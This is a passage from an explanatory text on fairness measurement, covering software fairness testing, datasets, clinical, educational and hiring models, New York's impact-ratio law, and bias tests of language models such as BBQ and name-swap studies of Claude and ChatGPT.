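Software engineers approached fairness through testing, and they had long had ways to test a program when nobody knows the right answer. For example, a tester who doesn't know what route a planner should return can still check that the trip from A to B is as long as the trip back.

Sainyam Galhotra, Yuriy Brun and Alexandra Meliou applied software testing to discrimination in *Fairness Testing* (2017). Their tool, Themis, needs only a description of which inputs are valid. To test a lending program, for example, it makes up applicants, submits them to the program and calculates two scores. The group score, a form of demographic parity, is the highest approval rate of any group minus the lowest. The causal score is the percentage of applicants for whom the decision changes when Themis alters only a characteristic such as race. Neither score requires knowing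 whether an applicant would have repaid the loan.

The three ran Themis on 20 systems, 12 of which came from earlier research that had tried to avoid discrimination. Several of the 12 still discriminated, partly because a method that removed discrimination by one attribute could increase it by another. One discriminated against as much as 98% of the inputs in some part of the range.

Themis detects programs that use a protected attribute, but both its scores can miss a program that uses a proxy for one. A bank that never asks for race gets a causal score of zero even if it refuses everyone from mostly black districts, because changing an applicant's race doesn't change the address. A causal model of the kind Kusner and colleagues used could catch this, but a tester would have to build and defend it. The group score also misses it if Themis draws addresses at random, because the invented applicants'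 addresses are then unrelated to their race. An auditor needs records of real people to detect a proxy.

By 2018 software fairness had its own workshop, FairWare. The survey *Software Fairness* (2022) cites both FairWare papers and Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 article, which treated bias as a defect like unreliability. Software engineers could have reached fairness testing from that article without help from FAT/ML, but they use the familiar group formulas. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) lists equalized odds, equal opportunity and demographic parity as the most widely recognised definitions in the field.

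Nepomuceno and Petrillo searched the Scopus database for computer-science papers that mention both "software" and "fairness", found 1,722, and narrowed them to 95. The earliest dated from about 2017. Most of the work concerned group fairness, and much of it corrected a model's outputs after training. Few studies looked for the causes of bias or dealt with the early stages, when a team decides what to build. Companies had taken little part, and most of the methods needed more development before industry could use them. The search missed papers that use the term "machine learning" but never "software", so the total is too low, but the omission is unlikely to explain the shortage of industrial partners.

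### Toolkits and datasets

Many people who compare groups learned the formulas from a program, a survey or a tutorial, and have never read a FAT/ML paper. IBM released AI Fairness 360, a toolkit with more than 70 measures, in 2018. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019), which became a standard introduction to the subject, says the toolkit was meant to move research algorithms into industry and give researchers a common benchmark. The survey also covers Aequitas, a toolkit that reports a model's results for each subgroup. AI Fairness 360 includes code for Feldman and colleagues' method of removing disparate impact and Hardt and colleagues' method of equalising errors. A programmer can apply either in a few lines, and so borrow from this research without citing it.

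Toolkits also influence which harms people look for. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, part of the guide to a toolkit that began at Microsoft, says that the software best suits harms of allocation and of quality of service, "since these are easiest to measure". As an example of a harm outside these categories, it describes a search engine that might omit Cahokia, the remains of a large Native American city, when asked for historical sites near St. Louis. The omission belittles a people's history even though no rate differs between two groups of users. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, which users can run the code without reading, notes that demographic parity can be the easiest measure to apply, but that anyone who uses it assumes either that the data misrepresent the world or that the world they represent is unjust.

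The comparison spread even further through shared datasets, and so did the datasets' faults. Most methods for fair classification have been tried on the same three datasets: Adult, German Credit and the COMPAS file that ProPublica published. Adult contains 48,842 records from a 1994 US census survey, and the task is to predict who earned more than $50,000. German Credit describes 1,000 bank customers from the 1970s.

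All three datasets have problems that can't be seen in the downloaded table. Ulrike Grömping showed in 2019 that the key supplied with German Credit was wrong. One code covers both single men and women who are or have been married, so nobody can recover the customers' sex, yet researchers had been comparing men and women in the dataset for years. In the same year Matthew Barenstein found that ProPublica had kept some people who reoffended but dropped people who hadn't, though it had followed both for equally short periods. This raised the apparent rate of reoffending from about 36% to 45%. The error hardly affects the error rates on which ProPublica based its case, but it distorts precision, on which Northpointe based its reply.

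The problem with Adult is its prediction task, which is whether a person earns more than $50,000. Moritz Hardt, who had co-founded FAT/ML, and three colleagues reported in *Retiring Adult* (2021) that 76% of all Americans in such data earned less than that, compared with 88% of black people and 89% of women. A model that predicts "no" for nearly every woman can therefore be accurate. When they moved the threshold, the gaps between groups changed considerably, and so did the apparent success of the methods for closing them. They published larger replacements drawn from recent census surveys. However, anyone who proposes a new method still has to compare it with older ones, and the published results for those are mostly on Adult.

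## How did medicine, education and hiring rules take up the comparison?

Doctors, educational psychologists and employers compared demographic groups long before FAT/ML existed. Since 1993, US law has required clinical trials funded by the National Institutes of Health to include women and minorities, and large trials must be able to show whether a treatment works differently for them. Psychologists had argued about test fairness in the 1960s, and employers already had the four-fifths rule. Researchers in all three fields still borrowed the newer formulas and the software that calculates them. The results depend heavily on qualities these fields have always found hard to measure, such as how ill a patient is or how good an employee an applicant would make.

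### A care programme that used cost to measure need

Many US hospitals offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complicated illnesses. This care is expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose who gets it. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used. Unlike ProPublica with COMPAS, they could see the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the outcome it was built to predict, and could link them to medical records.

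The study covered 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with the top 3% of scores for the programme and asked doctors to consider enrolling anyone above the 55th percentile. Although the algorithm did not use race, black patients at the cut-off for automatic selection had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

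The cause was the training label. The developer wanted to find the patients with the greatest need but had trained the algorithm to predict the next year's medical costs. Obermeyer and colleagues tested the scores with a form of calibration:

E[Y | R, black] = E[Y | R, white]

Here R is the score, Y is an outcome, and E is the average. The algorithm passes the test if Y is cost, but the same scores fail if Y is the number of chronic conditions. At the median score, black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995.

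Both results are possible because black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of conditions. All the patients had insurance, but poorer people can still find it hard to travel to a clinic or take time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to distrust of doctors and to the way doctors treat black patients. They cite a trial in which black patients randomly assigned to a black doctor accepted more preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

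To estimate the effect on enrolment, the team simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new algorithms on the same kind of data, each with a different label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each algorithm scored highest.

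| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A hospital could defend any of these labels, and the three algorithms perform about equally well by the usual measures. But the share of black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

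After the team contacted the manufacturer, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients. By one measure, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, leaving the rest of the method unchanged, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The new label may still understate need, because people who seldom see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on record.

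The paper clearly borrowed from fairness research. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of its four authors, had co-written the proof that calibration conflicts with balanced errors, and the paper cites that proof, *Gender Shades* and the work of Feldman and colleagues on disparate impact. Health researchers had known for at least two decades that less money was spent on black patients than on other patients with the same needs. The paper was new in showing that ranking patients by an accurate prediction of spending on their care would reproduce this inequality.

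*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) returned to the same programme to ask which inputs an algorithm should use when its label is biased. Developers usually add every input that improves prediction, but an input that improves the prediction of cost can worsen the prediction of illness. Distance from a hospital, for example, might help to predict who will spend little, even though people who live far away are no healthier. A developer who cannot replace a biased label may therefore do better by leaving some inputs out.

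### Fairness metrics in the clinic

Medicine already had names for the rates that machine-learning researchers were comparing. A test's sensitivity is its true positive rate, and its specificity is its true negative rate. Equalized odds therefore means that a test has the same sensitivity and specificity in every group. Doctors also knew that the right balance between the two depends on the disease. *Addressing Fairness, Bias, and Appropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Fletcher, Nakeshimana and Olubeko, 2021) compares a test for strep throat, where a false positive leads to a routine course of antibiotics, with an AIDS test, where it can bring stigma and distress. A clinic might therefore accept more false positives when testing for strep throat than when testing for AIDS.

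Fletcher and colleagues wrote for people who work in poorer countries, where the data may come mainly from the most powerful group and patients may have little legal protection. They applied the group definitions of fairness to a study of lung disease in Pune, India. They also warned that disease can differ biologically between groups, so a single cut-off may not be best for all of them.

Until 2021, US doctors openly used race in a standard formula for kidney function. The formula raised the estimate for black patients by about 16%, which could delay their referral for a transplant. Kidney specialists then recommended a formula without race. The campaign for that change came largely from within medicine, so it was more a parallel to the fairness research than a borrowing from it.

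A small study of mental health borrowed more directly from fairness research. Park, Arunachalam and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Mobile Phone–Based Mental Health Assessment Algorithms*, used records of phone calls to predict whether a person's mental health was high or low. Their best model was right for 87% of men and 71% of women, and it gave women the favourable result, "high", at 0.68 times the rate for men. The researchers then applied the repair method of Feldman and colleagues, using IBM's fairness toolkit, and the gap in accuracy shrank from 16 percentage points to less than two.

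Part of that improvement came from lower accuracy for men, which fell from 87% to 78%, while accuracy for women rose from 71% to 77%. The original gap is also uncertain, because the study had only 55 participants, 21 of them women. Park and colleagues ran each model 100 times on reshuffled data and reported that the difference was highly significant, but reshuffling does not increase the number of participants. A gap between about 15 correct results for 21 women and 30 for 34 men would arise by chance more than one time in ten.

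The study treated a ratio of 0.8 as a "legally accepted" threshold, although the four-fifths rule is an agency's rule of thumb about selecting employees. It also assumed that being classed as mentally healthy is the favourable result, but for an app that directs people to treatment, the worse mistake may be telling someone who needs help that they are well.

Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, argue that researchers should judge the doctor's final decision instead of the algorithm's output. Their main example is knee pain. Black patients in the US report more pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad on the usual scale, which doctors developed decades ago in a white British population. Emma Pierson and colleagues, including Obermeyer and Mullainathan, trained an algorithm in 2021 to predict the pain patients reported. It accounted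 for 43% of the racial gap in pain, compared with 9% for the usual scale.

Such an algorithm might be more accurate for black patients than for white ones, and would then fail a test of equal error rates. Grote and Keeling would still allow hospitals to use it if doctors' final diagnoses were fair. Their standard is reasonable, but it relies on doctors to notice and correct the algorithm's errors. In the care programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors made little difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, against 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Choosing the sickest patients at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

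### Reporting rules for clinical models

*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) notes that several checklists help people think about bias, but that hospitals have no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking the models they already use.

Medical journals have approached the problem through reporting rules. In 2024 Gary Collins and colleagues published TRIPOD+AI, a checklist of 27 items for papers that develop or evaluate a clinical prediction model. It replaced a 2015 version and added fairness throughout. Researchers should describe known health inequalities between groups, say whether they measured the outcome the same way for everyone, and report the model's performance for important subgroups. They should also explain anything they did to make the model fair. The checklist does not require a particular metric or limit the size of the gap between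 groups, much like the FAT/ML social impact statement.

Evidence on uptake is discouraging, though most of it concerns earlier papers. Constanza Andaur Navarro and colleagues examined 152 articles on machine-learning models in medicine and found in 2022 that the typical article reported only 39% of what the 2015 version of the checklist required. In 2025 Lillian Rountree and colleagues reviewed models that predict heart disease and Covid-19, and found that researchers rarely reported fairness metrics for sex or race. These findings provide a baseline for judging the new checklist, but they cannot show whether it works.

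### Which students will drop out?

Schools and colleges use similar models to find students who may fail a course or leave without a degree. In 2024 Denisa Gándara and colleagues trained such models on a national sample of American students. Among students who earned a bachelor's degree, the models wrongly predicted failure for 19% of black and 21% of Latino students, compared with 12% of white and 6% of Asian students.

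A college usually sees a risk score for each student and chooses its own cut-off. In *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis* (2019), Josh Gardner, Christopher Brooks and Ryan Baker proposed the absolute between-ROC area (ABROCA), a measure that does not depend on the cut-off.

An ROC curve shows what happens as a college lowers its cut-off and flags more students. The horizontal axis is the false positive rate, here the share of students who would have stayed but whom the model flags. The vertical axis is the true positive rate, the share of future dropouts whom it flags. A good model's curve rises steeply, because the model finds many dropouts before it raises many false alarms. ABROCA is the total area between the curves of two groups:

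ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC_A(t) − ROC_B(t)| dt

where t is the false positive rate. The invented figures below sketch two such curves, with straight lines between the points.

| False positive rate | 0% | 20% | 43% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropouts found among women | 0% | 60% | 71% | 80% | 100% |
| Dropouts found among men | 0% | 33% | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| Gap in percentage points | 0 | 27 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

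The women's curve is higher up to 43%, and the men's is higher after that. The area under each curve is 0.70, so an auditor who compared only those areas would find no difference. But the area between the curves is about 0.11. ABROCA adds the two gaps together regardless of which curve is higher, so they don't cancel out.

Gardner and colleagues tried the measure on five models and 44 online courses with more than four million learners. The gap between men and women varied with the algorithm and the inputs, and with the course, its subject and its balance of men and women. More accurate models were not systematically less fair.

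ABROCA counts any area between two curves as positive, so random differences between the curves always push it up. In 2025 Conrad Borchers and Baker, who had helped to invent the measure, simulated groups whose true curves were identical. ABROCA was often well above zero, especially when samples were small or few students dropped out. A college therefore needs to know how large a value chance alone would produce before it calls a model biased.

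A more basic limitation is that ABROCA depends only on how the model ranks people within each group, because ROC curves do. If a model added ten points to every woman's risk score, the ranking among women would stay the same, and so would ABROCA, but a college that applied one cut-off to everybody would flag many more women. ABROCA also weights all false positive rates equally, including those no college would tolerate, and it does not show which group is worse off. It is most useful for comparing models before anybody has chosen a cut-off. A college that has chosen one should check the error rates at that cut-off.

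ABROCA draws more on machine learning than on the older research on tests. Gardner and colleagues took the practice of evaluating a model on separate "slices" of its data from machine learning, and they were reacting to criteria such as equalized odds, which evaluate a model at one cut-off. Test designers use the question-by-question comparison described earlier to check whether part of a test measures something irrelevant. ABROCA doesn't check for this, and it assumes the recorded outcome is correct.

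A fair and accurate warning helps only if the school can act on it. Wisconsin has scored its public-school pupils for dropout risk for about a decade. In 2023 the news outlet The Markup reported that false alarms were 42 percentage points more common for black pupils than for white ones. Moritz Hardt and three colleagues then studied the system's effects. They found that it ranked pupils accurately, but they could not rule out that it had failed to improve graduation rates. They argued that the state could direct help just as well by looking at schools and districts, without scoring individual pupils.

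### New York's impact ratio

Hiring took up a measure of fairness that had itself come from employment law. Feldman and colleagues turned the law's four-fifths rule into a formula, toolkits distributed it under the name "disparate impact", and sellers of hiring software then cited it to employers. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, a paper at the 2024 FAccT conference, Watkins and Chen object that computer scientists mistook one part of the legal doctrine for the whole.

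New York City made a similar ratio compulsory. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two:

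impact ratio = selection rate of the category ÷ selection rate of the most selected category

If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of people in the category who score above the median. Suppose a tool screens 600 people:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 200 | 80 | 40% | 1.00 |
| White women | 200 | 70 | 35% | 0.88 |
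| Black men | 100 | 36 | 36% | 0.90 |
| Black women | 100 | 26 | 26% | 0.65 |

The impact ratio is 0.83 for all women together and for all black applicants together, which is above the four-fifths mark. Only the combined categories show how badly black women do. Kearns and colleagues and *Gender Shades* had made the same general point.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.65 has complied with it. A rejected applicant could still use that figure to help sue under other laws.

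For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement and lets employers decide whether theirs qualify. If an employer has posted nothing, an outsider can't tell whether it uses no such tool or is ignoring the law.

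The city's enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

### Why the four-fifths rule is a poor test

The ratio itself would still have weaknesses even with full compliance. In *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Raghavan and Kim (2024) argue that the ratio flags some practices that don't deserve scrutiny and misses others that do. Manish Raghavan is a computer scientist who co-wrote the 2016 proof about calibration with Mullainathan, and Pauline Kim is a law professor.

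One weakness of the ratio is that, like other fixed thresholds, it does not account for sample size. A firm that hires three of ten men and two of ten women fails with a ratio of 0.67, but hiring one more woman and one fewer man would reverse the result.

The result also depends on how selective the employer is. A firm that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of black applicants fails, with a ratio of 0.75, while a firm that hires 90% and 73% passes, with a ratio of 0.81. If each firm hired black applicants at the same rate as white applicants, the first would hire five more per thousand black applicants and the second 170 more.

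An employer can exploit this by changing the pass mark. The Federalist Society's *Is the Disparate Impact Doctrine Unconstitutionally Vague?*, which criticizes the whole doctrine, describes a hypothetical test that 80% of white and 63% of minority candidates pass, a ratio of 0.79. If the scores stay the same but the employer lowers the pass mark until 95% of white candidates pass, about 87% of minority candidates will pass too, and the ratio rises to 0.92. But the minority failure rate goes from 1.85 times the white failure rate to 2.6 times.

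Raghavan and Kim are more worried about developers who use the ratio as a target. Some developers test a model, remove the inputs that contribute most to the gap, rebuild it, and repeat until it passes. A lottery would also pass, so a good ratio is not evidence that a tool can identify good employees. A developer can also improve the ratio by adding well-qualified women to the test data, but this does not help the women who later apply. A model that passes on data from New York may also fail in Atlanta.

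They do see one advantage in comparing selection rates. The comparison needs no label, so a biased label can't distort it. Suppose managers have always underrated their black employees, and a model learns to predict those ratings. The model may look accurate and well calibrated for both races, just as the hospital algorithm did when it was measured against cost. But a gap in selection rates would still be visible, and would give someone a reason to question the ratings.

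For this reason they would keep the comparison and add to it. Before releasing a tool, a developer has data on how past employees performed. An outside investigator will not have these data later, since nobody observes the performance of rejected applicants. The developer should use the data to report how accurate the tool is overall and in each group, and whether a given score corresponds to the same performance in each group. It should also document how it chose the label. Passing such an audit should not protect an employer from a later lawsuit, because that protection would reward developers for choosing convenient data.

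### Measuring unjustified disparities

A gap in selection rates doesn't show whether the employer had good reasons for it. Researchers often try to account for such reasons with a regression, which estimates the effect of race while holding other recorded characteristics constant. In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) explain why this can hide the unjustified disparities that disparate-impact law addresses.

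In a simplified version of the facts in *Griggs*, 100 white and 100 black workers are equally able to do a job. Eighty of the white workers and 40 of the black workers have a high-school diploma. The company promotes everyone with a diploma and no one else, so the promotion rates differ by 40 percentage points. But an analyst who holds education constant will find no gap, because the company treats black and white workers with the same education alike. Controlling for education hides the effect of the diploma requirement, which the Supreme Court found unlawful. The legal scholar Ian Ayres called this included-variable bias.

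Jung and colleagues propose risk-adjusted regression instead. The analyst first uses all the available information to estimate how much good a decision would do in each case, for example how productive an applicant would be. They call this estimate "risk", R. The analyst then fits a model in which the probability of the decision depends only on R and the person's group:

Pr(decision) = β_group + β_R × R

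The difference between two groups' β_group is the disparity that risk does not justify. In the *Griggs* example, everyone is equally productive, so the disparity is the full 40 points. If the diploma had predicted productivity, the first step would have given it weight, and the disparity would have been smaller. Finally, the analyst calculates how far the result could change if the risk estimates were wrong.

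The team tested the method on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk, or pat down the outer clothing of, a person they have stopped if they think the person is armed. The team therefore defined risk as the probability that the person had a weapon. They estimated it from frisks in 2008 and 2009 and applied the estimates to stops in 2010 and 2011.

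Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the black people and 58% of the Hispanic people, and found weapons in 1.7% of frisks. An ordinary regression that held all the recorded circumstances constant reduced the 13- and 14-point gaps to three or four points. Risk-adjusted regression gave gaps of about 15 points, larger than the raw ones, because the white people officers stopped were more likely to be armed.

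The ordinary regression went wrong because officers recorded reasons such as "furtive movements" more often for people of some races, although these reasons were poor predictors of whether someone had a weapon. Holding such reasons constant amounts to accepting them as justified.

The risk estimates are uncertain, since officers see things they don't write down and nobody knows whether the people they did not frisk were armed. To test how much this might matter, the team deleted 20 important variables and measured how far the estimates moved. Errors of that size would still leave a gap of at least 7.5 points between white people and black or Hispanic people, so that finding is fairly secure. Officers frisked Hispanic people more often than black people when risk was low and less often when it was high, so a single average comparing these two groups would be misleading.

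Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, two of the five authors, had argued in 2018 that a court should treat people of equal risk equally. The new method measures how far decisions depart from that standard and, like the standard, depends on choosing the right outcome. A weapon is a relatively clear outcome. An analyst who applied the method to the hospital programme and measured benefit by cost would find almost no disparity, because the hospital selected black and white patients with the same predicted costs in the same way. An employer that used biased performance ratings as the outcome could also find almost no disparity.

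Jung and colleagues acknowledge that some institutions cannot say exactly which outcome they want, such as a college that values academic promise, character and a varied class and so has no single quantity to predict. Officers frisked even the lowest-risk people more than 40% of the time, so a better strategy could find nearly as many weapons with far fewer frisks, particularly of minorities. Jung and colleagues also ask whether the law requires anyone to adopt such a strategy, which courts have mostly not settled.

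### The law at the end of 2026

The US government has stopped enforcing much of the law that these methods test compliance with. In January 2025 the EEOC removed its guidance on hiring software from its website. In April President Trump ordered federal agencies to give the lowest priority to disparate-impact rules, and that September the EEOC moved to close its remaining complaints that relied on disparate impact alone. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 2026 and the EEOC's plan to rescind its guidelines, both described earlier, were further steps away from enforcement.

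Employers still face private lawsuits. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man who had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening software sued Workday itself. In 2025 a federal judge allowed him to seek other applicants over 40 to join his age discrimination claim. At the state level, California adopted rules on automated hiring decisions in 2025, and since January 2026 Illinois has banned employers from using artificial intelligence in ways that have a discriminatory effect.

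Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids racial discrimination by schools, hospitals and other organisations that receive federal money, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue under it over disparate impact. Only federal agencies could enforce the rules against disparate impact, and the Justice Department deleted its own in December 2025. A family that thinks a dropout-prediction model wrongly flags black pupils therefore has less legal protection than a rejected job applicant.

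The European Union has slowly moved towards requiring such checks. Its AI Act's high-risk category includes software that screens job applicants, decides on admissions or grades students, as well as software in many medical devices. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act does not prescribe a formula or an equivalent of the four-fifths rule.

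The Act also addresses a dilemma raised in the 2015 FAT/ML call for papers: researchers need to know people's race to check for discrimination but are often not allowed to collect it. European data-protection law normally forbids the use of information about ethnicity, religion or health. The Act allows developers of high-risk systems to use it if this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias and other data, such as artificial records, would not be enough. They must protect the information and delete it afterwards. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 extended this permission to other AI systems.

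The same amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems in hiring and education from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for medical devices to 2 August 2028. EU equality law already forbids indirect discrimination, its closest equivalent to disparate impact, so employers can break the law by using a biased tool before the Act requires anyone to check it.

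## How is the comparison applied to language models, and how does it bear on AI alignment?

Researchers designed the fairness formulas for tools that give one answer about one person, such as whether to refuse a loan. A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude on these models, and a person may use the same chatbot to write a cover letter, interpret a blood test and invent a bedtime story.

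Equalized odds requires a decision, a known group and a true outcome, and all three may be missing when a chatbot writes a cover letter. The chatbot doesn't accept or reject the user, so there is no selection rate. It may not know the user's race or sex, and an auditor may not know them either. There is also no correct cover letter to count errors against.

### Why the older definitions fit badly

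*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) examines the established definitions of fairness and concludes that each is either meaningless for a general-purpose model or unworkable in practice. Michael Ekstrand, who had helped bring the comparison to recommender systems, was a co-author.

A lender can at least delete the column that records race, but text has no such column. In the paper's example, Alice had an easy time on her trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal. If "Portugal" is deleted, a reader can no longer work out that she probably went to Brazil. Deleting the obvious words would not be enough anyway, because language models can guess an author's age, sex and location from ordinary Reddit posts.

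Group fairness also has to be measured on a particular population. A county can check a bail tool on its own defendants, but a chatbot serves people everywhere, and a model that treats groups equally in one population may not do so in another. Different uses also have conflicting requirements, since a lender should ignore an applicant's sex while a doctor may need to know a patient's.

Another problem is that a chatbot can meet fair exposure, the standard for search engines, without sending visitors to any website, because exposure is equal when no website gets any. If someone asks for coffee shops in San Francisco, the chatbot can share its recommendations fairly among them. But when the question is how coffee beans are roasted, it can answer with information taken from websites that get no visitors in return.

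"Impossibility" is a strong word for this argument. Chouldechova and Kleinberg proved theorems, whereas Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically and that somebody may yet invent a definition that works. Also, an employer who uses a language model to sort applicants is making yes-or-no decisions, so an auditor can calculate the usual rates. The paper makes it implausible that a model could be certified as fair at everything. Most tests of language models are narrower, and supply one of the elements that the fairness definitions need and a general-purpose model lacks.

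### Questions with a right answer

*BBQ* (2021), the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, puts back the correct label. It consists of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about short scenes, which the team wrote around stereotypes that other people had documented. Each scene has a vague version and a clear one, and each version comes with two questions. An invented example:

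| | Vague scene | Clear scene |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A cleaner's son and a judge's son took the same school entrance exam. | The same, plus: The judge's son failed, and the cleaner's son came top. |
| Who did badly? | Not enough information | The judge's son |
| Who did well? | Not enough information | The cleaner's son |

The model can choose either boy or "not enough information". The vague scene tests whether it relies on a stereotype when it has no evidence, and the clear scene tests whether it still relies on the stereotype when the evidence contradicts it.

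A model gets four results: its accuracy on each kind of scene and a bias score for each. For clear scenes, the bias score is

2 × (answers that match the stereotype ÷ answers that name a person) − 1

For vague scenes, the tester multiplies this by the share of questions the model got wrong. Suppose a model answers 1,000 vague questions and correctly declines to guess in 900. Of its 100 guesses, 70 match the stereotype. The formula gives 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, and multiplying by the 10% of wrong answers gives 0.04. Researchers usually report this as 4. The scale runs from −100 to 100, where 0 means no bias in either direction, according to *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025).

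A bias score means little without the model's accuracy. A model that always replies "not enough information" gets a perfect result on the vague scenes but is useless on the clear ones, and a model that guesses at random also has a bias score of about 0. Averages can mislead too, because a model could do badly on a small category with little effect on its overall score. In the breakdown in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-role Debates as Feedback for Bias Mitigation in LLMs* (2024), questions that combine race with sex or social class make up 46% of the total, and questions about sexual orientation make up 1.5%. The stereotypes are also American, so a good score is little evidence that a model is unbiased about caste in India.

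### Changing the person in the question

Social scientists have long tested for discrimination by changing a name. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers thousands of fictitious job applications. Applications with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with black-sounding names. Mullainathan later co-wrote the proof about calibration and the study of the hospital care programme. The practice of testing language models by changing names therefore comes from economics as well as computer science.

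In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) ran such a test at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They had a language model write questions that each called for a yes-or-no decision about a person, where "yes" was always the better result for that person. They removed faulty questions and kept 70, on matters such as mortgages, parole, organ transplants and whether to go on a date. One question is whether to offer an accountant a job when she has excellent references but little experience.

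The team filled in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which made 9,450 questions. In another version, they gave the person's age and a name associated with a race and gender. They recorded the probability p that Claude 2.0 would answer "yes", and converted it to log odds, ln[p ÷ (1 − p)]. The discrimination score is a group's average log odds minus those of a 60-year-old white man. If he has a 50% chance of a "yes", a score of 1 means the other person has a 73% chance.

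Claude favoured women, non-binary people and every non-white group over white men, and was less favourable to people over 60. The racial and gender effects were smaller when only a name indicated a person's race and gender. Rewriting the questions in other styles changed the size of the effects but not their direction. Tamkin and colleagues could only speculate about the cause. The people who rated answers during training may have had unusual preferences, or the model may have overgeneralised from training meant to counter racism and sexism.

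Adding a sentence to the question removed most of the difference. Of the two most effective versions, one said that the law forbade the model to consider protected characteristics, and the other asked it to decide as if it had never seen them. The average score fell to about 0.15, which would turn a 50% chance into about 54%, and the decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones.

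The questions have no right answers, so the study could not check whether Claude chose well. A model that approved everybody would get a perfect score. The method can also miss discrimination through proxies such as an address, as can the software-testing tool Themis. The team did not look at combinations of traits, such as older black women, and it warned that a good result would not justify letting a model make such decisions.

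### Fairness to the person typing

People more often use a chatbot to write their own résumé than to screen other people's. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) therefore studied how OpenAI's models treat the user. ChatGPT can remember a user's name, so the team could take the first message of a real conversation, change the name attached to it and generate new answers. David Robinson, a co-author, had spoken about policymakers at the first FAT/ML workshop ten years earlier.

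In one example, a user asks for five simple projects for "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. The team counted it as a harmful stereotype if a woman's name produced the first reading and a man's name the second. Because a chatbot can give different answers to the same person, some of these pairs arise by chance, so the team subtracted the pairs that went the other way. If 30 pairs in 1,000 fit the stereotype and 10 go against it, the net rate is 2%.

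The study covered six models, two genders, four racial groups and 66 common tasks, over millions of conversations. Another language model compared the answers, partly so that people would not have to read private chats. For gender, the net rate of harmful stereotypes was below 0.1% across random English messages. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks and exceeded 2% when the older GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories. No other model averaged above 1% on any task.

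The biases were 3 to 12 times as large before the last stage of training, in which developers use reinforcement learning to reward the answers people prefer. When the prompt was only "44:4", a model that had not been through this stage responded to "Melissa" with text about a ratio of adults to infants, and to "Anthony" with text about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. After this stage, the model's output for both was that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

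These results are reassuring about names, but outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because the conversations are private. The model that judged the answers agreed well with human raters about gender and less well about race, so the low figures for racial stereotypes are less reliable. Even a rate below one in a thousand can matter when hundreds of millions of people use a product, and no single user would notice the pattern.

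### The same quality for every user?

Eloundou and colleagues also compared the quality of the answers, including their accuracy and clarity, and found no significant difference by gender or race. This resembles the comparison of word error rates in speech recognition, except that every imaginary user typed the same words, whereas real groups of users may write differently and ask about different things.

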